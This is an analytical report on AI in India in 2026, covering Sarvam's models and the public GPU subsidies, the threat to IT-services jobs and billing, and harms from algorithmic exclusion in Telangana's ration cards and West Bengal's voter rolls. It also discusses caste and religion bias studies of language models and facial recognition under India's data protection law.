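The November update is a clear improvement. Kanchwala's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* reports that it averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational assistants, almost level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3). A compressed version runs on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital or state department could keep it on its own premises. Output costs 25 rupees per million tokens, which Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* describes as an introductory price. That is roughly a quarter of a dollar, or close to a third of Google's price of $0.85, although Kanchwala repeats an estimate of less than a fifth.

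Flash-Lite is Google's range of small, cheap models, and Sarvam itself places its update in that class. In December 2026 no Indian model is near the frontier. By November OpenAI had used about 10,000 AI agents working together for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The gap is hard to measure because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index and has no score for Sarvam on the new version (Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam*). In April, though, Sarvam's best model was well behind an open model of similar size that was already eight months old.

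In July 2026, Sarvam announced plans for a model with more than a trillion parameters and promised to price it at a fifth of what global rivals charge (Kanchwala, in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). Raghavan says it will be for coding, cybersecurity, and work on biomolecules and manufacturing that small models can't do. If it succeeds, language will no longer be the main argument for Indian models.

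### Subsidised GPUs

The IndiaAI Mission gets its computing power from private companies, which bid to supply GPUs at an hourly price, rather than from a large public data centre of its own. The government pays part of the bill for start-ups, researchers and students who apply to use them. The government puts the pool at 38,000 GPUs, and in February 2026 it promised 20,000 more. A bidding round described in October is meant to add 10,000, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

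Fourteen companies have won bids, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services. The lowest bids in the first three rounds averaged about 115 rupees per GPU-hour, and about 140 rupees for Nvidia's H100. Renting 4,000 H100s for a month at that price would cost around 40 crore rupees before any discount. Buying them at $40,000 each, the upper end of current prices, would cost $160 million, about three times the $54 million that Sarvam had raised by March 2026. Sarvam could hardly have trained its models without rented chips.

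Accounts of the subsidy differ. Kumar says the mission gave about 20 start-ups a 40 per cent discount and paid the subsidy to cloud providers, not to Sarvam. Unnamed sources quoted in Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* said companies building foundation models would get free computing for that work, and the 40 per cent rate was for other uses.

Even with full subsidies, the scale is small by international standards. According to activatesignal, leading American and Chinese labs train on clusters 10 to 50 times larger than Sarvam's, or roughly 40,000 to 200,000 GPUs. India's whole public pool would fall just short of the bottom of that range, and many users have to share it.

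Despite the low prices, a senior official told Business Standard in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore plans to let suppliers sell spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. Under the new bidding terms it will also buy five years of GPU time in advance, which moves the risk of weak demand from the suppliers to the taxpayer.

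Two weeks later, founders described the opposite problem in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Sheetal Lalwani, co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said it would take three to six months to get the GPUs he had been promised. An investor said an engineering team could lose a whole quarter waiting for a GPU.

Both accounts could be true. Juspay wants chips that it controls, for steady commercial use, whereas the public pool lends time to approved applicants. Some of the pool's cheaper chips, such as Intel's Gaudi 2, also may not suit software written for Nvidia's. If this is the explanation, adding more GPUs on the same terms will not help much, and the government would do better to make the existing ones easier to use.

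### Chinese models and American chips

In mid-November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for other companies on GPUs in India. Six of the eight models were Chinese, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, and only one was Sarvam's. The launch came in the same week as Raghavan's speech about digital colonies and drew a loud backlash, with critics asking why a company with public support was offering Chinese models.

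Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, defends the service as a way for Sarvam to earn money while it does slower research, but accepts that public money was in a sense subsidising GPUs for Chinese models. Kumar denies this, saying Sarvam obtained the Token Factory GPUs without government support. He also says many Indian companies want fast service and need their data to stay in the country.

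People disagree largely because they care about different kinds of sovereignty. Token Factory supports independence fairly well, since it keeps data in India and lets customers switch between models. But it doesn't add to India's prestige, and Indian developers would still depend on Chinese labs to keep publishing their best work.

Dependence on foreign chips is harder to end. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, lists India's heavy reliance on imported GPUs among the country's main weaknesses, along with research spending of only 0.6 per cent of GDP. In August 2026 Yotta planned to order 95,000 Nvidia GPUs, two and a half times the public pool, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). The order would greatly increase the computing power in India but also deepen the country's reliance on one American company. The government wants chips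 made in India. Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* reports a two-year target, but matching Nvidia would be far harder than producing a working chip.

The other recurring objection is that few people use the models. Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model* reported just 12 downloads of Param 1, BharatGen's model for Hindi and English, in the period it covered after the release. Sarvam-M also had a slow start, and one critic warned that Sarvam could become a "patriotic alternative" that people praise but don't use. Its defenders replied that downloads are a poor measure of a technical achievement. That defence is reasonable for early research models, whose main product may be a team that knows how to train the next one. It is weaker for a model that the public has paid for on the grounds that millions of Indians need it.

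Cost underlies all of these objections, and it is why Nilekani would leave the largest models to others. Supporters can fairly answer that Sarvam achieved a lot with 4,000 GPUs. A trillion-parameter model will cost much more, and it will test whether that efficiency holds at a larger scale.

### The frugal AI proposal

In November 2026 researchers at IIT Madras proposed a middle course in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026). They reject both imitating the American and Chinese model race and merely adding local interfaces to foreign systems. They want the government to put "right-sized" systems ahead of what they call "prestige-driven model maximalism".

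Their method starts with the task. A department would write down what the service must do and what limits it faces, such as poor connections, cheap phones or a fixed budget. It would then ask whether a form or a simple rule would be enough. If not, it would test the smallest model first and move to a larger one only if the evidence showed it was needed.

In one of the paper's examples, a decision tree, a simple and long-established kind of program, diagnoses a farmer's diseased crop from structured data about the soil. A small language model on a local machine then explains the result in conversational Tamil. This leaves less room for a made-up diagnosis, because the language model only puts the decision tree's result into words.

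Ravindran and colleagues also want public money to pay for shared datasets, tests and language tools, much as it paid for the systems behind UPI. They would cap the total computing each public programme uses, since people tend to ask for more answers when each one is cheaper. To measure what dependence costs, they suggest recording each time an official uses a frontier model where a smaller Indian one would have sufficed.

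On this view, sovereignty is the ability to design, run, inspect, adapt and switch systems. India could achieve this with many modest models and "does not need a single sovereign supermodel". This is probably the most useful definition in the Indian debate, because an auditor could check a public service against it.

The proposal would still leave India dependent on frontier models, however. One of its main techniques is distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and Ravindran and colleagues acknowledge that the gains still depend on large "teacher" models. Most of these teacher models are foreign. The researchers also propose that India adopt defences developed elsewhere against cyber threats that every country faces, and save its own effort for risks particular to India. That is sensible as long as other countries share their defences in time.

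Small models suit crop advice, benefit forms and translation, where a department can define a good enough answer in advance. They suit scientific research and advanced cybersecurity less well, because a more capable model may find things that no one thought to specify. The government could reasonably make small models the default for public services and still pay for one or two attempts at large ones, provided it judged those attempts by what they enable Indian engineers to do next.

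## The fear for jobs in IT services, and the industry's answer

Sarvam trained its models with a core team of around 15 engineers. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services exporter, had more than 584,000 employees in March 2026, according to The Star's *The end of ‘easy’ IT jobs?* (2026). Companies like TCS grew by selling the time of large numbers of engineers to foreign clients. AI threatens that business because it cuts the time the work takes.

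### How the industry charges for its work

Under a traditional contract, the client pays for each person on the project, by the hour or the month, so a firm that wants more revenue hires more people. The usual billing unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working time. An Indian engineer costs the client much less than an American one, and the Indian firm keeps the difference between what it charges for the engineer and what it pays.

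Project teams are usually shaped like a pyramid. A few experienced people at the top design the system and deal with the client. Below them, many recent graduates write, test and document routine code and answer support requests, all of which AI now does well. In December 2026 N.R. Narayana Murthy, a co-founder of Infosys, told students at IIT Gandhinagar that AI was increasingly taking over such work. Oneindia's *AI To Hit India's IT Fresher Jobs?* (2026) reports his view that mass hiring may not return soon.

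In an illustrative contract, a client pays for 100 engineers, and AI tools let each of them produce 30 per cent more. The same work would then need only 77 people (100 divided by 1.3), and at unchanged rates the firm's revenue from the contract would fall by 23 per cent. To keep all 100 engineers, the firm would have to find 30 per cent more work, so clients would have to keep spending as much as before and get more software instead of a smaller bill.

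Dugar, a Reuters reporter, wrote in September 2026 that clients were demanding steep price cuts and that TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech were increasingly tying their fees to results instead of hours. According to the Vietnamese news site Index.vn, Francisco D'Souza, a former head of the outsourcing company Cognizant, has warned that firms will struggle to expand if they keep billing by the hour after AI has reduced the hours their work takes.

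The table compares the two ways of charging. It assumes each engineer brings in $50,000 a year and costs the firm $30,000, and it leaves out the price of the AI tools.

| | Engineers | Client pays | Staff cost | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, billed by the hour | 100 | $5.00m | $3.00m | $2.00m |
| With AI, billed by the hour | 77 | $3.85m | $2.31m | $1.54m |
| With AI, same price for the finished work | 77 | $5.00m | $2.31m | $2.69m |
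| With AI, finished work at a 20 per cent discount | 77 | $4.00m | $2.31m | $1.69m |

Charging by result can restore the firm's profits. In this example, the firm could offer a discount of almost 14 per cent and still make more profit than it did before AI. But the contract employs 77 people however the firm charges, so an executive and a junior tester could differ over whether the change is good news, even if they accept all the same facts.

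The losses would probably fall mostly on junior engineers. If 60 of the 100 engineers were juniors and the firm made all its cuts among them, it would need 38 per cent fewer juniors. It might not have to dismiss anyone. If a dozen people leave the project each year anyway, the firm can get down to 77 engineers in about two years by not replacing them. The losers would then be students who would otherwise have been offered jobs.

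A lot also depends on how fast the 30 per cent gain arrives. If it takes five years, the amount of work has to grow by about 5 per cent a year to keep everyone employed, compared with 14 per cent a year if it takes two.

### The fall in IT shares

Investors were already nervous before 2026. The Nifty IT index, which tracks ten large Indian IT companies, fell 12.6 per cent in 2025, according to Infinity Compliance's *Nifty IT slides to four-month low* (2026). Then Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself), to automate work in areas such as law, sales and marketing.

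On 4 February 2026 the Nifty IT index fell 5.9 per cent. Infosys lost 7.2 per cent and TCS 7 per cent (Mudgill, *Anthropic AI tool*, 2026). The index fell 6.4 per cent over the week, its worst in four months (Rediff, *Worst Week In 4 Months*, 2026). On 12 February it fell another 5.5 per cent, while the broader Nifty 50 index lost only 0.6 per cent. By then the IT companies had lost 4.6 trillion rupees in market value since 4 February (Rediff, *What Caused Nifty IT's 6% Fall On Thu?*, 2026). The next day, shares in the five largest companies fell by up to 8 per cent during trading.

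Strong American employment figures also contributed to the fall of 12 February by making an early interest rate cut less likely. Vinod Nair, head of research at Geojit Investments, listed this cause first. Other analysts doubted that large companies would adopt the new AI tools as quickly as the market feared. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsights, expected an impact of 5 to 10 per cent on core coding in generic technology services, and 10 to 15 per cent on operations such as finance, procurement and human resources.

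Some newspapers reported larger numbers. The Free Press Journal headline referred to an "AI SaaSpocalypse", a pun on software as a service, and to fears of 40 per cent "revenue deflation". Lokmat Times ran the same text, so the two count as one report. Much of the coverage was written for the companies' shareholders rather than their employees. The headline of Mudgill's *Infosys, TCS, Wipro, HCL Tech* (2026), for example, included the question "is it time to buy?"

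Indian IT shares rose on 15 September after AI executives called for slower development, so investors seem to think faster AI is bad for these firms. But share prices reflect expected profits, which can rise while a firm employs fewer people, as in the table.

### Khosla, the columnists and NITES

Vinod Khosla, an Indian-American venture capitalist, makes the most extreme prediction. In February 2026 he said IT services and business process outsourcing (BPO), which includes call centres and payroll, would disappear "almost certainly within the next five years", according to Business Today's *‘IT, BPO services will disappear in the next 5 yrs’* (2026). At the New Delhi summit that week he said outsourcing could be "gone by 2030", according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

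Khosla wants young Indians to sell AI-based products to the world instead, and he thinks India could become the largest exporter of them in 15 years. By his dates, outsourcing would collapse about ten years before the new industry fully succeeded. He also expects robots to mature in five years, so his deadline for outsourcing may reflect a general view of how fast AI is moving more than a study of Indian contracts. His firm was an early investor in OpenAI, which gives him a financial interest in AI replacing outsourced work.

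The columnist Aiyar (2026), in *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, gives a more convincing account, in which jobs disappear more slowly. He argues that AI takes over tasks first and jobs later. In his example, two customer service agents with software do the work of ten, and companies freeze hiring before they cut staff. The contract above follows much the same pattern. Some of his evidence is weaker. He asked seven chatbots which occupations were at risk, and they agreed on the sequence, but chatbots learn from much the same writing, so their answers are hardly independent. He also points out that none of them estimated how many jobs AI would create.

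Some of the alarm comes from people who have run IT companies. Halder reports in *AI Impact Summit 2026* that Vineet Nayar, a former head of HCL Technologies, warned at the summit that IT companies may put profit ahead of creating jobs.

Among workers' groups, the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate (NITES) has made the most specific demands. In November 2026 it asked the government to make companies disclose how many people they lay off because of AI, give notice and fair severance pay, and provide effective retraining. Its president, Harpreet Singh Saluja, accepts that companies may use new technology to raise productivity but says they must take responsibility for the employees whose livelihoods it affects. He dismisses online courses as superficial and wants retraining judged by its results, according to 林's *防堵AI引爆科技業裁員潮 印度勞工團體促立專法保障* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. NITES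 also wants the government to bring Nasscom, the large companies and workers' representatives together to agree on a policy.

Requiring companies to disclose why they cut jobs would be useful but hard to enforce. If a company loses a contract, adopts AI and cuts a department in the same quarter, it can attribute the cut to either the lost contract or AI.

### What Nasscom and the company chiefs reply

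During the February fall in share prices, Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, called fears that tools like Claude Cowork would eliminate technology services "strongly wrong". According to Visit in Rajasthan's *‘Concerns wrong’*, he reasoned that large companies have complex systems and regulatory duties and need someone to manage them. Ravi Kumar, the head of Cognizant, argued that if companies could simply plug in a tool and get results, "that value would have already shifted over the last three years". This is a good reason to expect slower change than Khosla does, but a weaker reason to expect no change, because the tools of 2026 can do much more than those of 2023.

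The industry mainly hopes that cheaper software will lead clients to order more of it, including projects they could not afford before. Nasscom also expects AI to create work, because companies will need to modernise old applications, clean up their data, protect their systems and supervise their AI agents. In June 2026, Nasscom put the industry's revenue from AI services at $10–12 billion, according to IANS's *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector* (2026).

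The industry's AI revenue is still small compared with the possible loss. If every IT services contract lost the same share of its revenue as the one in the example, the industry would lose about $34 billion of its $149 billion in services revenue, roughly three times what it now earns from AI. Many contracts won't lose that much, but some of the AI revenue may be existing work relabelled as AI.

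Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, is more dismissive of the fears than his fellow founder Murthy. In October 2026 he described predictions of widespread disruption to the industry as "disaster marketing", according to Free Press Journal's *AI Will Not Destroy Jobs, India Can Lead Global AI Adoption*. He said technology is only about 30 per cent of a typical project, and the rest is governance, safeguards and business requirements. If he is right, and AI speeds up only the technology part, the contract in the example would need 93 people rather than 77. However, junior engineers do much of the technology part, and the client's own staff may do much of the rest. Nilekani expects many future jobs for young Indians to come from small businesses with three to five employees.

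Companies also point to retraining. Nasscom counts more than 2 million professionals with AI skills, but only 100,000 to 200,000 have advanced training, so Saluja's complaint about online courses may apply to many of the rest. Infosys now trains recruits for 19 to 23 weeks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Its human resources chief, Sushanth Tharappan, called the new job market "pure Darwinism". Cognizant's India chairman, Rajesh Varrier, was more reassuring in Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* (2026). In India, "freshers" are newly hired graduates.

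Retraining doesn't solve a problem for entry-level staff, who have learned the trade by doing routine work. If nobody resets passwords or writes simple code, it is unclear how anyone will learn to judge whether a complicated system will work. Juniors could supervise AI and correct its mistakes instead, but a white paper from IIT Madras leaves open whether companies will redesign the jobs or just hire fewer people, according to Deshmukh's Japanese summary, *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘* (2026). Companies that hire fewer people may run short of experienced staff later, as industry experts warned in CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026).

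By November Nambiar sounded more worried. He warned in an interview with Nikkei Asia that graduates could find it harder to enter the industry until software exporters had adapted, and said he did not want to gloss over this. If colleges did not change their courses quickly, he said, students might graduate with outdated skills. He still had little doubt that the industry would survive, but he estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of companies would, according to IT之家's *印度IT行业领袖警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview.

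This does not quite contradict what he said in February in defence of the industry as a whole, since an industry can survive and still have fewer places for beginners. According to DT Next, he has also called generative AI "overhyped" in the short term but "underestimated" in the longer term.

Others doubt that the existing companies will benefit. Rohit Tandon, who leads an AI practice at Deloitte in the United States, expects newcomers without old habits to drive the change in India, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did in America ahead of Microsoft and Oracle. He made the comparison in Business Standard's *India's IT giants face identity crisis as AI disrupts traditional biz model* (2026). Deloitte competes with the Indian firms for consulting work, which gives it a reason to call them outdated.

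### Why IT jobs carry so much political weight

The industry employs only about 1 per cent of India's workforce, but it has offered good pay, modern offices and a chance to work abroad to people whose parents had none of these. According to an official estimate cited by Nikkei Asia, nearly 2.6 million students were enrolled in engineering and technical colleges in the year to March 2026. Many of them hope for a technology job.

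Families often borrow to pay for the degree. For example, a loan of 800,000 rupees at 10 per cent interest over seven years would cost about 13,300 rupees a month. A graduate who earns 30,000 rupees a month can just about afford that, but the parents may have to pay if the graduate waits two years for an offer.

The salaries also support other people. Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Pune grew with the industry, and its employees there buy flats, eat in restaurants and hire drivers and domestic workers. *India's AI Employment Paradox* (Ranjan, 2026) describes a chain from degree to job to salary to spending. If companies hire fewer graduates, builders and shopkeepers would lose business too.

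Graduate unemployment was a serious problem before AI could have had much effect on it. Azim Premji University estimates that the number of unemployed graduates almost quadrupled between 2004 and 2023, to around 11 million. Index.vn used the same number in a headline about AI disrupting the software industry "as 11 million graduates lose jobs", which misrepresented the result of two decades of weak job creation as AI layoffs.

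Aiyar accuses politicians of ignoring the threat. The charge fits elected leaders better than their advisers. Prime Minister Modi said in Paris in 2025 that "work does not disappear due to technology, only its nature changes". A government presentation, V. V. Giri National Labour Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on World of Work*, opens with the quotation. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) treats job losses as a real possibility, depending on choices made now. In September 2026 the government's Chief Economic Adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, warned in a speech that entry-level jobs could disappear, according to IANS's *AI could pose major challenge to management education by replacing entry-level work* (2026). The Free Press Journal's headline on the speech was *'Bottom Rungs Being Sawn Off'*.

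Politicians may find the problem easy to avoid because a hiring freeze is less visible than a factory closure. The graduates affected do not gather in a crowd as laid-off factory workers do, but wait at home in different towns, wondering whether they are at fault. The government also promotes AI as a route to inclusion and growth, so a minister who dwells on job losses undercuts the official message.

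In late November 2026, three days before the report of NITES's demands, Nasscom asked for the next national budget to include a three-year scheme to help companies develop AI services and retrain employees, according to IANS's *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). Nasscom, which had called AI an opportunity for much of the year, was now seeking public money to help cover the cost of adjusting to it.

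NITES's main demands, notice and severance, would help people who already have jobs but not students who never get an offer. One of Nasscom's tax proposals might do more for students. Companies can claim an employment-linked deduction for staff who earn up to 25,000 rupees a month, and Nasscom wants to raise the limit to 100,000. That could make graduates cheaper to hire, although the government would also subsidize some hires that companies would have made anyway.

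## The case that the main dangers are exclusion, surveillance and bias

The digital-rights groups and scholars who prioritise present harms worry mainly about automated systems that public bodies already use. They consider talk of development and talk of extinction distractions, because one presents AI as a gift to the poor and the other places the danger in the future. Aggarwal and colleagues favour public AI projects but share much of this outlook. They contrast Western worries about self-driving cars with a risk they see as more pressing in India, that software will misdirect benefits people need to live.

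### How Telangana screened its ration cards

The best-documented case comes from Telangana, a southern state with more than 30 million people. Poor families there hold cards that let them buy subsidised grain. Families that own a car or a business, or have a member with a regular job, are not eligible. Officials used to check eligibility through home visits and paper documents. In 2016 they also began to consult Samagra Vedika, a system first built for the Hyderabad police, which combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Officials could overrule the system only if they gave reasons and evidence, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation for Al Jazeera.

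The same man may appear as "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one database and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another, so a search for identical names would miss many true matches. Samagra Vedika therefore uses entity resolution, a technique for estimating whether two records describe the same person. The exact design is secret, but Amnesty International (2024) describes how such software usually works:

1. It cleans the records and groups those that might match, because comparing every pair among Telangana's 380 million records would take too long.
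2. It compares the pairs within each group and scores their similarity. Telangana seems to use names, addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and fathers' names.
3. It treats pairs that score above a chosen threshold as the same person and links their records.

The system then checks the combined profile against the rules for ration cards and tags anyone who seems to break one.

Lowering the threshold identifies more real car owners but also links more strangers to each other. The state has said both that its technology "never misses the right match" and that it keeps false accusations to a minimum, but moving the threshold to improve one makes the other worse. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, points out that a government has to find enough fraud to justify the cost of the system, which gives it a reason to set the threshold low.

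High accuracy can also hide many mistakes. Suppose that 5 per cent of a million families own a car, and the software correctly tags 95 per cent of them as owners but wrongly tags 3 per cent of the rest. It would classify nearly 97 per cent of families correctly. But it would tag 47,500 families with a car and 28,500 without one, so more than a third of its tags would be wrong.

Bismillah Bee, the wife of a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, lost her ration card in 2016 and then waited four years for a decision on her renewal. Officials refused it in 2021 because the software had matched her husband, Syed Ali, to Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. A local charity helped her trace the car's real owner, and officials admitted the mistake, but they turned her down again, wrongly claiming that her family earned too much. She was still waiting in January 2024.

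### What the numbers show, and what remedy people had

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019. The software can't have caused all of these cancellations, since they began before the state adopted it. The activist S.Q. Masood took the state to court, where his lawyer argued that the state had cancelled cards by algorithm without hearing the holders, Deccan Herald reported. In April 2022 the judges ordered officials to make field checks on all the cancelled cards, about 1.9 million by the petition's count (Supreme Court of India's *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022)).

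By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for a fresh check. It had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent. Officials had previously said that the system linked a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

The true share of wrongful cancellations could be higher or lower than 7.5 per cent. Families who knew they qualified were probably more likely to apply, which would raise the figure. But officials often sided with the system even when they saw contrary evidence, which would lower it. Roughly 1.4 million cancelled cards led to no application. Some holders had presumably died, moved away or never qualified, and others may not have known they could apply.

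Going to court did not bring quick relief either. Officials had also refused Maher Bee a card over a car her family didn't own. In November 2023 the state's High Court found that she was eligible whenever the state next issued cards. Two months later Telangana invited new applications and used the same technology to screen them, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). It issued more than 561,000 new cards in July 2025 (NewsMeter's *Telangana HC upholds Rosmerta Technologies’ disqualification from smart ration cards tender*) and launched smart cards for 10.5 million families in August 2026 (Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026)). These totals don't show how many wrongly removed families got their cards back.

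Independent testers have not been able to examine the software. The state refused to release the code because the supplier, Posidex, had rights over it. Amnesty International then planned to run invented records through a similar product that Posidex sells, but couldn't afford it. Other states have built comparable databases. Haryana's database wrongly listed thousands of people as dead, and they lost their pensions, according to The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists.

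### The government's reply

Telangana's IT secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, answered that the old home visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He said Samagra Vedika was transparent and that field checks had confirmed its accuracy. Posidex says it can save a state a few hundred crore rupees a year.

The state can reasonably argue that fraud and error are expensive. In *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme*, India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found that Telangana had paid 1,175 crore rupees in pensions over three years to about 202,000 ineligible people. The auditor recommended linking the scheme to other departments' databases, which Samagra Vedika does.

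But the pensions department had already identified those 202,000 people for exclusion and kept paying them, so better matching would not have saved that money. The audit also suggests that human checks are worthwhile. In a survey of 480 pensioners, 32 gave answers that made them seem ineligible. The state investigated and confirmed that 15 were ineligible, found that 11 were eligible and had yet to settle the other 6. A savings estimate based on all 32 would have been far too high.

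The auditor also found nearly 99,000 eligible people waiting for pensions, some for up to three years. The state attributed the delays to its budget. Governments also exclude people without using algorithms, so a return to paper would not guarantee anyone a pension.

The right to appeal is the weakest part of the official reply. Three months after the Supreme Court's order, Telangana had not processed 58 per cent of the applications for a fresh check, and families that have lost their grain rations can't easily wait.

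### The voter rolls

A larger and more recent case concerns the right to vote. In 2025 the Election Commission began revising the rolls in several states to remove dead people, duplicates and voters who had moved. Its software compared voters' details with rolls more than twenty years old. It flagged a voter if, for example, more than six people claimed the same ancestor, or if a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older. By mid-December it had flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, or 41 per cent of the voters there, according to The Reporters' Collective. A senior election official told the group that nobody had tested how well computers had read the old rolls.

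West Bengal removed 9.1 million names from its voter roll before its election in April 2026. Mohan (2026) reported in *India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness* that officials reviewed about 6 million of these and reinstated 3.2 million, but 2.7 million people stayed off the roll, which closed before most of them could appeal. One woman, Sabera, lost her vote because her name was spelled Chabera on the old roll. The Sabar Institute, a research group in Kolkata, found no pattern by community in the early removals, but said the software filter applied afterwards disproportionately affected Muslims, women and transgender people.

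The Supreme Court said the software's assumptions about families were "not based on ground realities", but did not reverse the deletions. In August 2026, in reply to a request about its criteria, the commission said it did not hold the information but state offices might (The News Minute's *ECI has no record of what constitutes ‘logical discrepancy’ in SIR*).

A clerk could apply this software's known rules by hand, though news reports call it AI. A computer applied them to millions of people at once, using unreliable records, and voters had to prove that its results were wrong.

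### Why Western fairness tests fit India poorly

Researchers at Google had described many of the conditions behind these failures years earlier, in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021). They interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and others who had spent at least ten years working on social justice or with marginalised communities, and studied news reports and policy documents about AI in India.

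The researchers found "unquestioning AI aspiration" in government, law-making and the media. Their interviewees said that public bodies trusted automation too much and adopted it too early for important decisions. Most of them work on injustice professionally, so their accounts are more reliable on what happens to poor communities than on what officials think. One journalist said that India's technology press rarely asked the state hard questions. That is less true now, because Indian reporters have uncovered much of what the public knows about the ration cards and voter rolls.

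A standard fairness test compares how often a model makes mistakes about different groups, such as black and white Americans, so testers need to know who belongs to which group. In India a surname often hints at caste, the hereditary ranking that still affects jobs and marriages, but researchers have no large public dataset of names like the one from the American census. Postcodes are also less useful than in America, because slums and expensive houses often stand side by side.

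The test also assumes that each record describes one person. Many Indian women borrow phones from relatives, and men often answer household surveys for them, so data in a woman's name may describe her husband. Half of Indians, mostly women, villagers and Adivasis (India's indigenous peoples), had no internet access at the time and may be missing from the data altogether. A lender could make equally few mistakes about the men and women in its data and still shut out most poor women, because they aren't in the data.

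The same fact can mean different things in different places. One interviewee said a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but makes its owner the richest person in a village. Language is also a barrier, since many AI systems worked in English, which only about a tenth of Indians understood.

Sambasivan and colleagues also question the goal of Western methods for making algorithms fair. Many borrow from American ideas of equal opportunity, whereas India's constitution allows quotas, called reservations, to make up for centuries of oppression. An algorithm that ignores caste could satisfy an American rule while undermining India's reservations.

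### Caste and religion in language models

Newer studies measure bias in the models behind chatbots. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for advice on salaries, raises, counter-offers and freelance prices. They kept the worker's qualifications the same and changed one detail at a time, such as caste, religion, gender or home region. Across 39,150 prompts in English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, the answers differed by 20.2 per cent on average. A gap of that size would mean advising one engineer to expect 10 lakh rupees a year (a lakh is 100,000) and an equally qualified one to expect about 12.25 lakh.

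The average doesn't record the direction of the differences, so it doesn't show which groups lose. Random changes in a model's answers would also raise it, and an adviser may have good reason to quote different pay in a village and a city. But the researchers report systematic gaps on all six types of identity. The models included expensive American ones and Sarvam 105B, which was built in India, so building a model there does not by itself remove the problem.

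Models may also infer caste from indirect clues. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) used questions that gave too little information to justify a stereotyped answer. On a scale where zero means no bias, caste bias averaged 0.60 in models that anyone can download, compared with 0.23 and 0.15 in two closed models from Anthropic and Google. When the questions supplied the missing facts, the downloadable models' scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. The high scores are a problem for a government that wants to run cheap, downloadable models in public services, but the drop suggests that giving a model the facts of each case could reduce the bias.

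In *Sima AIunty* (2026), models rated possible marriages lower the further apart the couple were in the caste hierarchy, and marked down Dalits, who are at the bottom of it, the most. Some of the questions asked how far society would accept a match, so a low score may partly reflect an accurate prediction of other people's prejudice, but a matchmaking service that used the scores would still pass that prejudice on.

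Some audits overstate the bias specific to combined identities, such as Muslim women. If a model rates women as more anxious and Muslims as more depressed, it will rate a Muslim woman as both, and a common method counts this as a bias specific to Muslim women, although it is only the sum of two separate biases. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this in 13 downloadable models, and the share of combined identities with a specific bias fell from 7.1 to 3.0 per cent. A further test found that caste and class still compounded each other in 12 of the 13 models.

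None of these studies tested a system that decides who gets a ration card, but their findings are a good reason to test such systems before officials put language models in them.

### Facial recognition, policing and the data protection law

In early 2020 the authorities used facial recognition to help arrest more than a thousand people in Delhi. Sambasivan and colleagues call them protesters, while a news report they cite places them at a riot. An official statement defended the software by saying, "It does not see faith. It does not see clothes." But the Delhi police's system was reportedly very inaccurate and unable to tell boys from girls. Another company, working for police in eight states, had retrained a Western model on photographs of film stars, who are mostly fair-skinned.

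Delhi also introduced predictive policing, which uses past records to predict where crime will happen. If police have patrolled Muslim or Dalit areas more heavily, they will have recorded more crime there, and the software may send them back. In 2015 Muslims made up 14 per cent of the population but 20 per cent of prisoners awaiting trial. That gap could have several causes, but a model trained on such records would treat all of it as information about crime.

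This evidence is several years old, and facial recognition has improved a great deal since. Better software should reduce wrongful arrests, but it also makes everyone at a lawful protest easier to identify.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does little to prevent that. Under Section 17, most of the Act's duties don't apply to anyone who processes data to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and the central government can exempt any state body altogether on grounds such as security or public order. Section 7 lets the state reuse data from approved government databases to provide benefits without asking for consent again. People can demand corrections mainly to data they have consented to share, so the Act might not have helped Bismillah Bee. People can still go to court, because the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, but few who depend on subsidised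 rice can afford to.

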